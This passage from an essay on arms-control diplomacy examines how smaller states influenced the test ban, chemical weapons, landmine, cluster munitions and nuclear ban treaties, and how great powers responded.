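The Southeast Asian countries are still bound by their promises to one another, so the design did protect their treaty from a veto. But it cannot make a great power want to join. The drafters could have offered a less demanding protocol, as the nuclear powers pressed them to do, but that would have protected the region less.

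### Two decades of seismology

The argument about detecting underground tests had defeated the eight non-aligned states in 1962. A group of scientists brought together by a Swedish initiative later made it less of an obstacle, despite a discouraging precedent. In November 1959 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had sent experts to Geneva to settle how well a monitoring network would work. Jacobson and Stein recount that the Soviet scientists had instructions not to accept anything that made detection look harder than it had the year before. The Americans had brought new data suggesting that it was harder. The experts had about two and a half weeks to agree, and spent some of that time arguing about their agenda.

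Console writes in *The GSE Story* that another such meeting, in July 1973, convinced Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at the Swedish defence research establishment, that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They concluded that experts needed to work together continuously with a clear mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976, the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for detecting seismic events. The conference restricted the group to seismology for political reasons, according to *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*. By August 1991, the group had reached its 32nd formal session, chaired by Dahlman (Conference on Disarmament, 1991).

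An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. To tell them apart, and to work out where and how deep an event was, analysts need recordings from stations in several countries. The stations have to measure in compatible ways and send their results quickly to a centre that compares them, so the group spent much of its time on formats, procedures and communications.

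The group tested its ideas in three trials. In 1984 the participating countries mostly exchanged measurements, such as the times when waves reached each station. In 1991 they also exchanged recordings of the waves. The third trial was meant to be as realistic as possible, with rapid collection of data from around the world, and began full operation on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996). By then governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the trial became a rehearsal for the treaty's monitoring system. Ringdal considered seismology the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies, largely because of the group's work.

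The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) attributes much of the group's success to its distance from political negotiations. The members had a mandate from governments, but their research did not depend on whether the superpowers were close to a treaty, and they usually were not. The same distance meant that the group could do nothing to make the superpowers agree. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on a complete test ban from 1977 to 1980 without concluding one. Multilateral negotiations began only in January 1994, more than seventeen years after the group's creation.

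Smaller states organised the work and contributed much of the expertise, but the United States provided some of the most expensive parts. Staff from NORSAR, a seismic observatory in Norway, had important roles in the group from the beginning. According to a book description from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, the United States had paid for NORSAR, partly because it wanted to know about Soviet tests. The Americans also ran the experimental data centre for the third trial.

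Once multilateral talks on a test ban began, the nuclear powers controlled their pace. The chairman, the Mexican ambassador Miguel Marín Bosch, hoped to finish before a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in spring 1995. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that the nuclear powers prevented this. China wanted to keep testing, and France wanted to keep the option to test until it had elected a new president. The test ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996, after both had finished their tests.

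There might still have been a treaty without the group. No comparable group had worked on the other three technologies, which detect the sound of explosions in the atmosphere and the oceans and sample the air for radioactive material, yet negotiators designed networks for all three in about two and a half years. They could perhaps have done the same for seismology, but it would have been harder, because opponents had always said that underground tests were impossible to verify. If the seismic work had taken even a year or two longer, political conditions might have become less favourable before the negotiations ended, as the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

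The treaty has still not entered into force, because its text requires ratification by 44 named states, and the United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified. The monitoring network works anyway. Tibor Tóth, who was in charge of building it, wrote in a preface to Johnson's book that twenty stations detected North Korea's small test in 2006, when the system was only 60 per cent complete. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* argues that the treaty has nonetheless established a global norm against testing. The experts' group thus produced something useful that did not depend on the last few ratifications.

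### Australia's draft on chemical weapons

Australia came to the chemical weapons talks much later, when most of the bargaining was over. Governments had been negotiating a ban in Geneva for about a decade. The breakthrough between the superpowers came on 1 June 1990, when George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The accord never took effect, but it committed the two countries with by far the largest stockpiles to destroying most of them. In May 1991 Bush went further and dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve until other countries had joined a ban.

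Many disputes remained, and the conference worked by consensus. Its 39 members had a long working text with brackets around the passages they disagreed about. In March 1992 Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete draft convention with a proposed answer to every open question. He described it as a way to speed up work on the official text, not as a rival to it. In a letter, the Australian Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (1992) apologised for a late reply and blamed "a certain Senator Evans and his initiative", which suggests that the initiative took up much of diplomats' time.

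Australia already agreed with the United States on tear gas. Most countries that had expressed a view held that the existing ban on chemical warfare covered it, but these two had disagreed with this view since the Vietnam War. The Australian draft included an exemption similar to the one the United States wanted. The conference later compromised by permitting tear gas for riot control but not as a method of warfare.

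The talks then moved fast. On 26 June the chairman circulated the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which explained his compromise package, including its provisions on short-notice inspections, the chemical industry and the make-up of the executive council. The conference agreed on a 190-page text on 3 September, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached* (1992). The agreement came less than six months after the Australian draft and ended ten years of negotiation. The convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993.

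Evans (1993) said in a speech that his strategy had worked, and credited Australia's diplomats and technical experts. The timing partly supports him. But the Gulf War of 1991 had reminded everyone why they wanted a ban, the largest owners had already made their main concessions, and Germany, which held the chair, was pushing hard for a result that year. The conference would probably have reached agreement without the Australian draft, perhaps some months or a year later. That delay might have mattered little, or it might have led Washington and Moscow to reconsider the text. But without the concessions of 1990 and 1991, it is difficult to see how any Australian draft could have succeeded.

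### What the successes have in common

The table compares the five cases. The interest column covers the great powers' own reasons for wanting the result, apart from anything the smaller states did.

| Agreement | What smaller states contributed | When | Great-power interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | A compromise on inspection that the treaty did not use, and pressure to end fallout | 15 months before the Moscow talks | Strong for ending atmospheric tests, weak for a complete ban |
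| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The basic exchange of promises | 1958 to 1961, before the superpowers' own drafts | Strong after China's test |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI | The article itself and some of its wording | 1967 and 1968, while the superpowers needed signatures | Very weak |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | The entire treaty and its protocols | Two to twelve years before the nuclear powers ratified Protocol II | Mild, at little cost |
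| Comprehensive test ban | The design and trials of the seismic network | From 17 years before the multilateral talks until their end | Too weak for a treaty until the Cold War ended, then enough to sign |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A complete draft that settled the open questions | The last six months of a ten-year negotiation | Strong after 1990 |

Timing does not explain why one effort failed and the others succeeded. Ireland and Sweden acted years early and Australia acted very late, yet all three were useful. Neutrality does not explain much either, since Ireland and Sweden were neutral but Australia and Norway were American allies.

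The successful proposals were all fairly clear on the points that mattered most to the great powers. American officials could see that Ireland's wording left NATO's weapons where they were. A government considering signing Protocol II knew what it would be giving up. The 1962 memorandum was vague about the one question that divided the two superpowers, and the eight states that wrote it declined to settle that question when asked. The vagueness got both superpowers to discuss the text, but it also let each claim that the text supported its own position. Someone who drafts a compromise for two rivals probably has to be willing to tell one of them that it is wrong.

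In the successful cases, the smaller states also asked for little that the great powers were unwilling to give. Ireland's formula restrained other countries, and the Latin American zone kept weapons out of a region where the nuclear powers did not want them. Both superpowers had offered to destroy chemical weapons before Australia wrote its draft. Article VI is the main exception. The superpowers' treaty would have been pointless unless the smaller states signed it, so those states could ask for something in return, though they got only a promise to negotiate.

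None of the five fully follows the sequence that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend, in which a small group sets demanding rules and reluctant states later accept them in full. Tlatelolco comes closest, but the nuclear powers kept their arsenals and signed a much less demanding promise written for them instead of accepting the members' rules.

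## Whether a treaty without the great powers changes their conduct

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is probably the best available test of whether a coalition's treaty can change the conduct of great powers that reject it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and researchers have tracked mine use, production and casualties since the treaty took effect in March 1999. Unlike the Latin American states, the states behind it did not write a weaker pledge for outsiders to sign. Members may never use, make, buy, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes near. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and can request an extension only for the clearance.

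### The bargaining in Oslo

About 90 governments negotiated the final text of the landmine treaty in Oslo in September 1997, eleven months after Canada publicly launched the process. Russia and China did not take part. The United States joined only for this last round and asked for several changes. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, the United States wanted to keep using mines in Korea and wanted a definition of banned mines that would exempt three American anti-tank systems.

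These systems scatter anti-tank mines together with antipersonnel mines, which stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank ones. The draft treaty already allowed anti-handling devices, which set off an anti-tank mine when somebody tampers with it, if the device was part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The American delegation proposed adding "or near", which would have made an antipersonnel mine lying close to an anti-tank mine a legal anti-handling device. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", according to Velin's report from the conference, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997).

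The US delegation later dropped the Korean exception and asked instead for a nine-year delay, which would have let it keep mines in Korea until about 2006. Its package also included an opt-out clause, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, and Washington said it would sign only if the whole package was accepted.

Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of this, but the African states would not. They made up about a third of the participants, several had some of the world's worst minefields, and the conference could take decisions by a two-thirds majority. Another reason for refusing, according to Velin, was that delegates did not expect Russia or China to sign any clear ban soon, however much the others weakened the text for the Americans. The coalition had been flexible about time. According to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, a history by the International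 Committee of the Red Cross, an early draft gave states one year to destroy their stocks and five to clear their land. But the coalition would not let one rich member go on using mines while Angola and Mozambique gave theirs up.

It is hard to say how much harm the refusal did. A delay until 2006 now looks like a small concession, since twenty years after that date the United States still has no treaty obligation to give up antipersonnel mines. But an American signature would have meant little unless two-thirds of the Senate voted for ratification. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, praised Bill Clinton's decision not to sign as "a courageous act".

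### How a ban might reach outsiders

Supporters of the treaty hoped that states outside it would find mines harder to justify, buy and use alongside allies. The most important of these pressures was stigma, the damage to a state's reputation from using or keeping a weapon. Richard Price, a political scientist, explained in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) how campaigners created it. They tied the ban to rules that armies already accepted, above all the rule that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants. They also made governments publicly justify a weapon that had previously needed no justification.

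Both parts of Price's account fit what happened in 1997. In Oslo, the American and British delegations tried and failed to keep the preamble from implying that antipersonnel mines are indiscriminate by nature. Clinton then devoted a speech on 17 September to justifying his refusal to sign (Clinton 1997, *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*). He said that the mines in Korea lay where no civilians lived, and that as far as he knew America's self-destructing mines had never killed a civilian. When a reporter asked whether it pained him to be in the company of Russia, China, Iran and Iraq, he answered, "No, we're not in their company." He evidently felt the stigma, but the speech shows what a president thought he had to say, which is weaker evidence than what his army did.

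Trade restrictions put more material pressure on states outside the treaty. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty cannot buy or sell antipersonnel mines, so each new member removes a supplier and a customer. This matters to a small army that has to import its mines, but much less to Russia or China, because the mines are cheap and easy to make domestically. Even armed groups make their own, and these improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type.

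The treaty also forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it bans. Until late 2025, every NATO member except the United States belonged to the treaty. An American commander who wanted to lay mines in a joint operation could not ask allied engineers to help. The United States removed its mines from Norway, Italy and Spain after those countries joined. Germany and Japan, however, considered American mines on their soil to be outside their jurisdiction, so the mines could stay. The rule's effect on the United States therefore depended on how strictly each ally interpreted it.

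Money for clearance gives poor, heavily mined countries a reason to join the treaty, because members have a right to seek help and richer members must provide some. It puts no pressure on a great power, and the United States became the largest donor without signing. Clinton cited this spending to argue that the country was already leading the effort. His government planned to spend $68 million on demining the following year, which he said was almost as much as the rest of the world combined.

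Adam Bower thinks that such pressures have changed what states outside a treaty do as well as what they say. *Norms without the great powers* (Bower 2015) treats the mine ban as a hard case because it goes against the wishes of the strongest military powers. Bower argues that treaties belong to a wider social system that puts pressure on members and non-members alike, and that the ban produced widespread changes of behaviour in both groups, including in the United States. His later book is more cautious. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of it, Bower finds that a number of outsiders have partly adapted to the norm and support an eventual complete ban.

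The annual UN vote on the treaty gives him some support. The resolution received 142 votes in favour and 18 abstentions in 1997, and 173 in favour and 14 abstentions in 2024. India, Pakistan, Iran and South Korea all said in 2024 that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join for security reasons. Such statements commit them to very little, though, and these states have made them for years. Russia used to abstain too, but in 2024 it cast the only vote against.

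### The numbers since 1997

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations, publishes *Landmine Monitor* every year. The campaign has no power to inspect and relies on governments' reports, press coverage and local researchers. The table compares the last two editions of *Landmine Monitor* with the position in 1997.

| Measure | 1997 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
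|---|---|---|---|
| States bound by the treaty | 0 (122 signed in December) | 166 | 162 |
| States that make mines or keep the option | More than 50 had made them at some time | 12 | 15 |
| Stocks destroyed by members | Not applicable | Over 55 million | Over 55 million |
| Casualties recorded in the previous year | No comparable count | 6,279 | 6,929 |

The clearest result is the destruction of landmine stockpiles. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 157 of the treaty's 162 members say they hold no stockpile and that 94 have finished destroying one. This was a real sacrifice for some governments, because they gave up mines they could have used later. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile. It began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024 but paused a year later.

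The list of producers also shrank considerably. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists twelve states outside the treaty that had not given up production, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be developing or making mines. China was among the others, which kept the option to produce mines but were not known to be doing so. A year later the list had grown to fifteen, and Poland had joined the states that appeared to be developing or making mines.

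Trade in mines between states had largely stopped by the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed. The United States imposed a moratorium on exports in October 1992, the same month six organisations founded the campaign. The exceptions are recent. Iran has advertised mines for export, the United States announced two transfers to Ukraine in 2024, and Polish officials have talked of selling mines to allies.

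Casualties are the hardest figures to interpret. Clinton said in 1997 that mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year, but this was an estimate, while the campaign counts recorded cases. Its count fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,300 in 2013. It has since risen again, and the figures for the last four years show where most of the recent increase came from. (Those for 2022 and 2023 are from earlier editions of the *Monitor*.)

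| Year | World | Myanmar | Syria | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,710 | 545 | 834 | 3,331 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 1,003 | 933 | 3,821 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 2,029 | 1,015 | 3,235 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 1,891 | 1,602 | 3,436 |

Myanmar and Syria, neither a party to the treaty, account for about 95 per cent of the increase since 2022. Myanmar's increase comes from a civil war in which the army and its opponents both lay mines. The army has used them every year since the *Monitor* began, apparently without much concern for stigma. In Syria the number rose although the fighting had largely ended, because many of the victims were civilians going home after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The totals also include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused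 1,540 of the casualties in 2024, about a quarter of the total but three times the number in 2020.

The earlier fall in casualties has similar explanations. Wars ended in Cambodia and Angola within a few years of the signing, and casualties there would have declined with or without the treaty. Mine clearance had also begun to reduce casualties before 1997. Clinton claimed that death rates from mines had already halved in the parts of Cambodia where Americans worked. The treaty probably helped by bringing in money and setting deadlines, but the casualty figures cannot show how much.

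Armies had also become less interested in mines. James Hollingsworth, a retired American general who had designed the plan for defending Seoul, told The Christian Science Monitor (*World Corners US on Land Mine Pact*) that the mines there were "more or less a nuisance" and easy for an attacker to remove. If he was right, many governments gave up a weapon in 1997 that they no longer much wanted. That would explain why the ban spread so quickly, but we could then learn little from the ban's successful years about whether it could restrain an army that thought it needed mines.

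### American policy under five presidents

The United States has come closer to obeying the treaty than either of the other great powers. It has not made antipersonnel mines since 1997, and its forces have used hardly any since the Gulf War of 1991. But its restraint began before the treaty. Clinton gave up long-lived mines outside Korea in 1996, some months before Canada launched the treaty negotiations, and the United States had destroyed one and a half million of them by the time of the Oslo conference. American forces then spent two decades fighting much weaker opponents, and minefields would mostly have hindered their own movements.

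Policy after 1997 is a better test, because presidents could by then respond to a treaty that most of their allies had joined.

| Year | President | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Clinton | Find alternatives to self-destructing mines by 2003, and to those in Korea by 2006 |
| 2004 | Bush | Drop the aim of joining, give up long-lived mines everywhere after 2010, keep self-destructing ones |
| 2014 | Obama | Stop acquiring antipersonnel mines and limit their use to Korea |
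| 2020 | Trump | Allow self-destructing mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances |
| 2022 | Biden | Restore the limit to Korea and rule out transfers |
| 2024 | Biden | Send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Reverse the earlier limits on use |

Bower published his article a year after Obama's decision, when the trend favoured his argument. Biden's 2022 policy supports it even more strongly. The United States, though not a member, adopted one of the treaty's rules almost word for word when it promised not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside Korea to do what the treaty prohibits. But a president could cancel the policy without asking Congress or notifying another government, and Trump did. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, American officials had begun to follow the norm but had never internalised it, since each new administration reopened the question.

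The latest *Monitor*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), reports that researchers who examined images from Iran think American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas in March 2026, using a system called GATOR. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, but GATOR normally drops antipersonnel mines along with them, and the American delegation tried to protect this type of mixed system in Oslo. The reports do not establish that antipersonnel mines fell on Iran.

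### Mines in Ukraine

Russia had no comparable period of restraint. Since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its forces have used at least thirteen types of antipersonnel mine, some made as recently as 2021. The campaign's researchers call this the most widespread use of the weapon in decades. There is no sign that the treaty reduced Russia's use of mines. Russian factories had continued to make them, so the loss of foreign suppliers did not matter. The government was also already under heavy sanctions for the invasion, so it had little more to fear from the stigma attached to one weapon.

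Russia's use of mines then put pressure on the treaty's members. Ukraine joined in the 2000s but never finished destroying its Soviet stocks. The Biden administration announced on 20 November 2024 that it would send Ukraine antipersonnel mines, and it announced a second delivery on 2 December. Between the two announcements, the treaty's members held a review conference in Cambodia, where landmine survivors protested against the decision (Human Rights Watch 2025). The United States had not broken the Mine Ban Treaty, since it had never joined. But it was helping a member break it, which it had promised not to do in a policy adopted two years earlier.

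In July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty until the war ended. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which in some cases allows a state to suspend a treaty. The campaign answered that the treaty prohibits mines "under any circumstances" and was meant to apply in war. The other members agreed, and their final report that December stated that the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Responsible Statecraft. Ukraine kept making and using mines, including 3D-printed ones and ones dropped from drones. The members could declare that Ukraine was still bound but could not make it comply, and few of them would have wanted to punish a country under invasion.

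### Five members leave

The treaty allows members to withdraw on six months' notice, but if a member is at war when the six months are up, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. A government that fears invasion therefore has to withdraw while it is still at peace.

Five did so in 2025. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed on 1 April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but should be able to prepare for changes in its security.

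The three Baltic states gave notice together in late June, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines lists their membership as ending on 27 December 2025. Finland's membership ended on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, each six months after the government gave notice.

Military officers in Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently seen less need than their ministers did to leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving. Their commander said that other weapons were more effective, that mines did not stop mechanised infantry, and that minefields needed constant watching. In December 2024 the head of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. Finland's military had written in 2022 that it did not regard antipersonnel mines as critical. Supporters of the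 treaty conclude that the ministers were making a political gesture. That may be true of Estonia, which Human Rights Watch does not list among the countries planning to acquire mines, but it is less convincing for Poland. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, more than a quarter as many as all the treaty's members have destroyed since 1999. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

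All five countries border Russia, and no other country has left. Of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia, only Norway is still in the treaty. The departures therefore look like a response to a particular threat rather than a general loss of faith in the ban. They still weaken the case that a coalition can change a great power's conduct by setting an example, because here Russia's conduct led members to leave the coalition. Estonia and Finland had joined relatively late, after years of voting for the treaty at the United Nations, and the campaign had cited them among its examples of how those votes could draw countries in.

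A looser treaty might have kept the states that withdrew. In Oslo the Americans wanted members to be able to withdraw if attacked. With that clause, Finland could have stayed in the treaty until an attack came, and might have gone decades without mines. But it would have had none on the day it was attacked, unless the treaty had let it keep a stock. The African states and the campaign to ban landmines refused the clause because the treaty would have stopped applying in the wars in which soldiers lay the most mines.

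The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, replies that the withdrawals and the new production "do not define the treaty". She points to Lebanon, which joined in 2026 during a conflict. Lebanon is a good counterexample, since its southern neighbour, Israel, is much stronger and has never joined. But Lebanon has old minefields to clear and can expect help with them, so it had more to gain from membership than Latvia did. The campaign can add that over 160 states have stayed, and that the five that left gave notice and waited out the notice period.

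The other members' response was mild, however. Besides the African Group, at least 22 states expressed concern about the withdrawals, and the campaign described the public reaction to the treaty's recent troubles as "relatively muted". Most of the governments that might have objected more strongly were allies of the five or depended on the same defence against Russia. A great power considering resuming mine use would have learned that even a member that leaves the treaty faces few consequences.

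## Whether a coalition's treaty obstructs a great-power deal

A treaty that the great powers ignore may achieve little. The more serious charge is that it does harm, because its supporters then reject a weaker agreement that the great powers would have signed. This charge is hard to test on landmines, but in November 2011 supporters of a coalition's treaty on cluster munitions stopped a weaker agreement that the United States, Russia, China and India were close to reaching.

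### From Geneva to Oslo and back

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or artillery shells that open and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some submunitions fail to explode and can kill civilians decades later. Governments first discussed limiting cluster munitions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which all four of those countries belong. Its members add rules through separate protocols. All members must consent to adopting a protocol, but it then binds only the countries that ratify it, as the Arms Control Association explains.

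In November 2006 the members could not agree even to start negotiating a ban. Norway instead invited the willing governments to Oslo, and they finished the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Ninety-four countries signed it in Oslo that December, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, and they have eight years to destroy their stocks. Its definition of cluster munitions excludes certain advanced weapons that carry only a few submunitions.

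The United States opposed negotiations in the CCW until 2007, when it asked for them. Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* describes this change as a reaction to the Oslo process. Article 36 is a British organisation that campaigned for the ban, so it has a reason to credit Oslo, but the dates fit. If it is right, the coalition prompted the great-power negotiation that its members later ended. The coalition also slowed that negotiation, since most CCW members were busy with the Oslo process and the CCW talks made little progress until 2010.

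### The terms of the draft protocol

The Geneva talks revived when a new chair, the Philippine diplomat Jesus Domingo, proposed to ban some of the cluster munitions made before 1980. Members still disagreed about important parts of his draft in August 2011, as the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Bomb Protocol's Status Uncertain* reported. Their mandate to negotiate ran out at the end of the year, so the review conference of 14 to 25 November was the last realistic chance to adopt the draft.

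| | Convention of 2008 | Draft protocol of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions made before 1980 | Banned | Banned at once |
| Later munitions | Banned, apart from a few advanced types | Banned unless fewer than 1 per cent of submunitions failed or the weapon had one safeguard, such as self-destruction |
| Time allowed | Eight years to destroy stocks | Up to twelve years before the ban on later munitions applied |
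| Main holders expected to join | European and other states with smaller stocks | The United States, and possibly Russia, China and India |

The United States based its case on who owned the weapons. In *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* (2011), the US State Department said that countries that would not join the Convention held 85 to 90 per cent of world stocks. Under the 1980 rule alone, the United States would have had to give up more than 2 million of its 6 million munitions, containing over 100 million submunitions. In *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011), the department added that this was about a third of the American stockpile and more than the Convention had prohibited.

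Human Rights Watch (2011), which helped lead the campaign for the Convention, disputed the comparison. The Convention's supporters had owned close to 200 million submunitions and had promised to destroy them all. According to another Human Rights Watch statement, twelve members had destroyed 589,737 munitions containing 64.5 million submunitions by September. The Americans could therefore claim that the protocol would ban more than Convention members had destroyed so far, but not more than they had agreed to destroy.

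The claim about a third of the stockpile also depends on whether one counts munitions or submunitions. The United States had earlier disclosed a stockpile of nearly 5.5 million munitions holding about 730 million submunitions, as Human Rights Watch noted that March. The 100 million submunitions the protocol would ban were about 14 per cent of that total. This share is lower because the old munitions held about 50 submunitions each, while the average for the whole stockpile was more than 130. Individual submunitions kill people, so the lower percentage is probably the better guide to the humanitarian effect.

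The proposed CCW ban on cluster munitions made before 1980 might have had little practical effect. The Heritage Foundation's *U.N. Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2011), which was sympathetic to the American position, mentioned that the United States no longer planned to use these munitions. Outsiders could not tell how the ban would have affected Russian or Chinese stocks, because the United States was the only CCW member outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions that had disclosed the size of its stockpile.

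### The last day in Geneva

About two-thirds of the CCW's members had signed or joined the Convention, so they could easily block the draft protocol. Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, objected that it went back on standards that humanitarian law had already set. According to Article 36's *Anti-cluster bomb norm shows strength at UN talks*, the European Parliament passed a resolution stating that EU countries in the Convention had a legal duty to oppose the protocol.

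On 25 November the United States and France proposed last-minute changes. More than 50 countries answered that there was no consensus, and the talks collapsed. China, India and Russia had tacitly supported the draft, according to the Arms Control Association, and India's ambassador said afterwards that her government was "disappointed" (Mehta 2011, *Statement by Ambassador Sujata Mehta*). Britain, a member of the Convention, had earlier expressed some support for a protocol but stayed silent in the official sessions, which suggests that membership had at least made it awkward for Britain to help the Americans in public.

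Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) treated the result as a successful defence of the ban. Steve Goose, the organisation's arms director, had called it "reprehensible" to consider a new law that allowed the weapons. The Convention would still have bound its members under the protocol, so they had little to lose legally, but they feared that the protocol would weaken the stigma against cluster munitions. A government using these weapons in 2012 had to defend something most countries had renounced, but with the protocol in force it could have answered that it was obeying a UN treaty.

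The United States replied that stigma cannot replace a rule when the main owners refuse to join. Ireland, which had hosted the final negotiations on the Convention, took this argument more seriously than the campaigners did. According to the United Nations record, it told the conference that the draft was an acceptable basis for negotiation, although it disliked the long delay and the 1980 limit. The Irish government later told parliament that it had seen value in strong commitments for states that could not yet join the Convention, provided the two texts were compatible (Oireachtas, 2012). At least one of the Convention's main supporters was therefore open to a weaker agreement, although it did not accept this one.

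### What the holders did without a protocol

In July 2008, a few weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon announced that from the end of 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. It cancelled the policy in November 2017. As with American landmine policy, a treaty would have been harder to reverse, and this is the best evidence that the failure to agree on a protocol in Geneva was a loss. The Senate might well have approved the protocol, because it had approved several others under the same convention in 2008.

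Russian forces have used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since the invasion of February 2022, and Ukrainian forces have also used them. In July 2023 the Biden administration began sending Ukraine American cluster shells. None of the three countries belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so none of them broke it.

The protocol would probably not have prevented these transfers. If it had taken effect in 2013, the twelve-year delay would have lasted until 2025, and only shells made before 1980 would have been illegal in the meantime. After that, it might have restrained the United States, but it seems less likely to have restrained Russia, which was already violating the UN Charter and would have had little to gain by observing a protocol on shells.

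Lithuania then became the first country to leave the Convention. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect in March 2025. The government cited the threat from Russia, as it did when it left the landmine treaty. A protocol with a twelve-year delay might have suited Lithuania better than the Convention, but it would also have given other members worried about their security a respectable alternative if they wanted to leave.

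### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The nuclear powers have made a similar charge against the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, often called the ban treaty. Its supporters trace it to the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose final document expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war, according to the *Treaty overview* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In December 2016 the General Assembly agreed to negotiate a ban, and governments wrote it in two sessions in New York in 2017.

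A United Nations conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. Members may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and must help victims of past use and testing. The Netherlands voted against the treaty. According to the United Nations, its delegate objected that members could not verify compliance, that the treaty conflicted with her country's commitments to NATO, and that its review meetings would overlap with those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so undermine that treaty. Singapore abstained and complained that the legal relationship between the two treaties was unclear.

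In October 2020, when the ban treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed to take effect, the United States wrote to countries that had ratified it, asking them to withdraw. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020), the letter claimed that the treaty "turns back the clock on verification and disarmament" and endangered the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said that Russia, China, Britain, France and America's NATO allies also opposed the ban treaty, and it told the recipients that they had "made a strategic error", according to the version of the report in the Times of Israel, *US urges countries to withdraw from UN nuclear ban treaty*. The treaty reached 50 ratifications within days and took effect on 22 January 2021.

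Supporters of the ban treaty answer that it is compatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires negotiations on disarmament but does not specify a forum. Project Ploughshares' *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* reports supporters' view that the ban treaty is a rare example of countries carrying out that obligation. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* reports their argument that the ban treaty also closes a legal gap, because the older treaty does not outlaw nuclear weapons outright.

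The complaint about verification has more substance. The ban treaty leaves checking that a nuclear power has disarmed to an authority its members have not yet chosen, and in December 2026 they were still discussing how to develop verification. But a country without nuclear weapons faces the same international inspections after it joins as before, so the unfinished plan for dismantling warheads does not make it easier for that country to build one.

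### Why three review conferences failed

If the ban treaty had seriously damaged the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the damage should be visible at the older treaty's review conferences. Its members meet about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus, and they failed to do so at the last three conferences.

| Year | Main dispute | Who objected | Position of the ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
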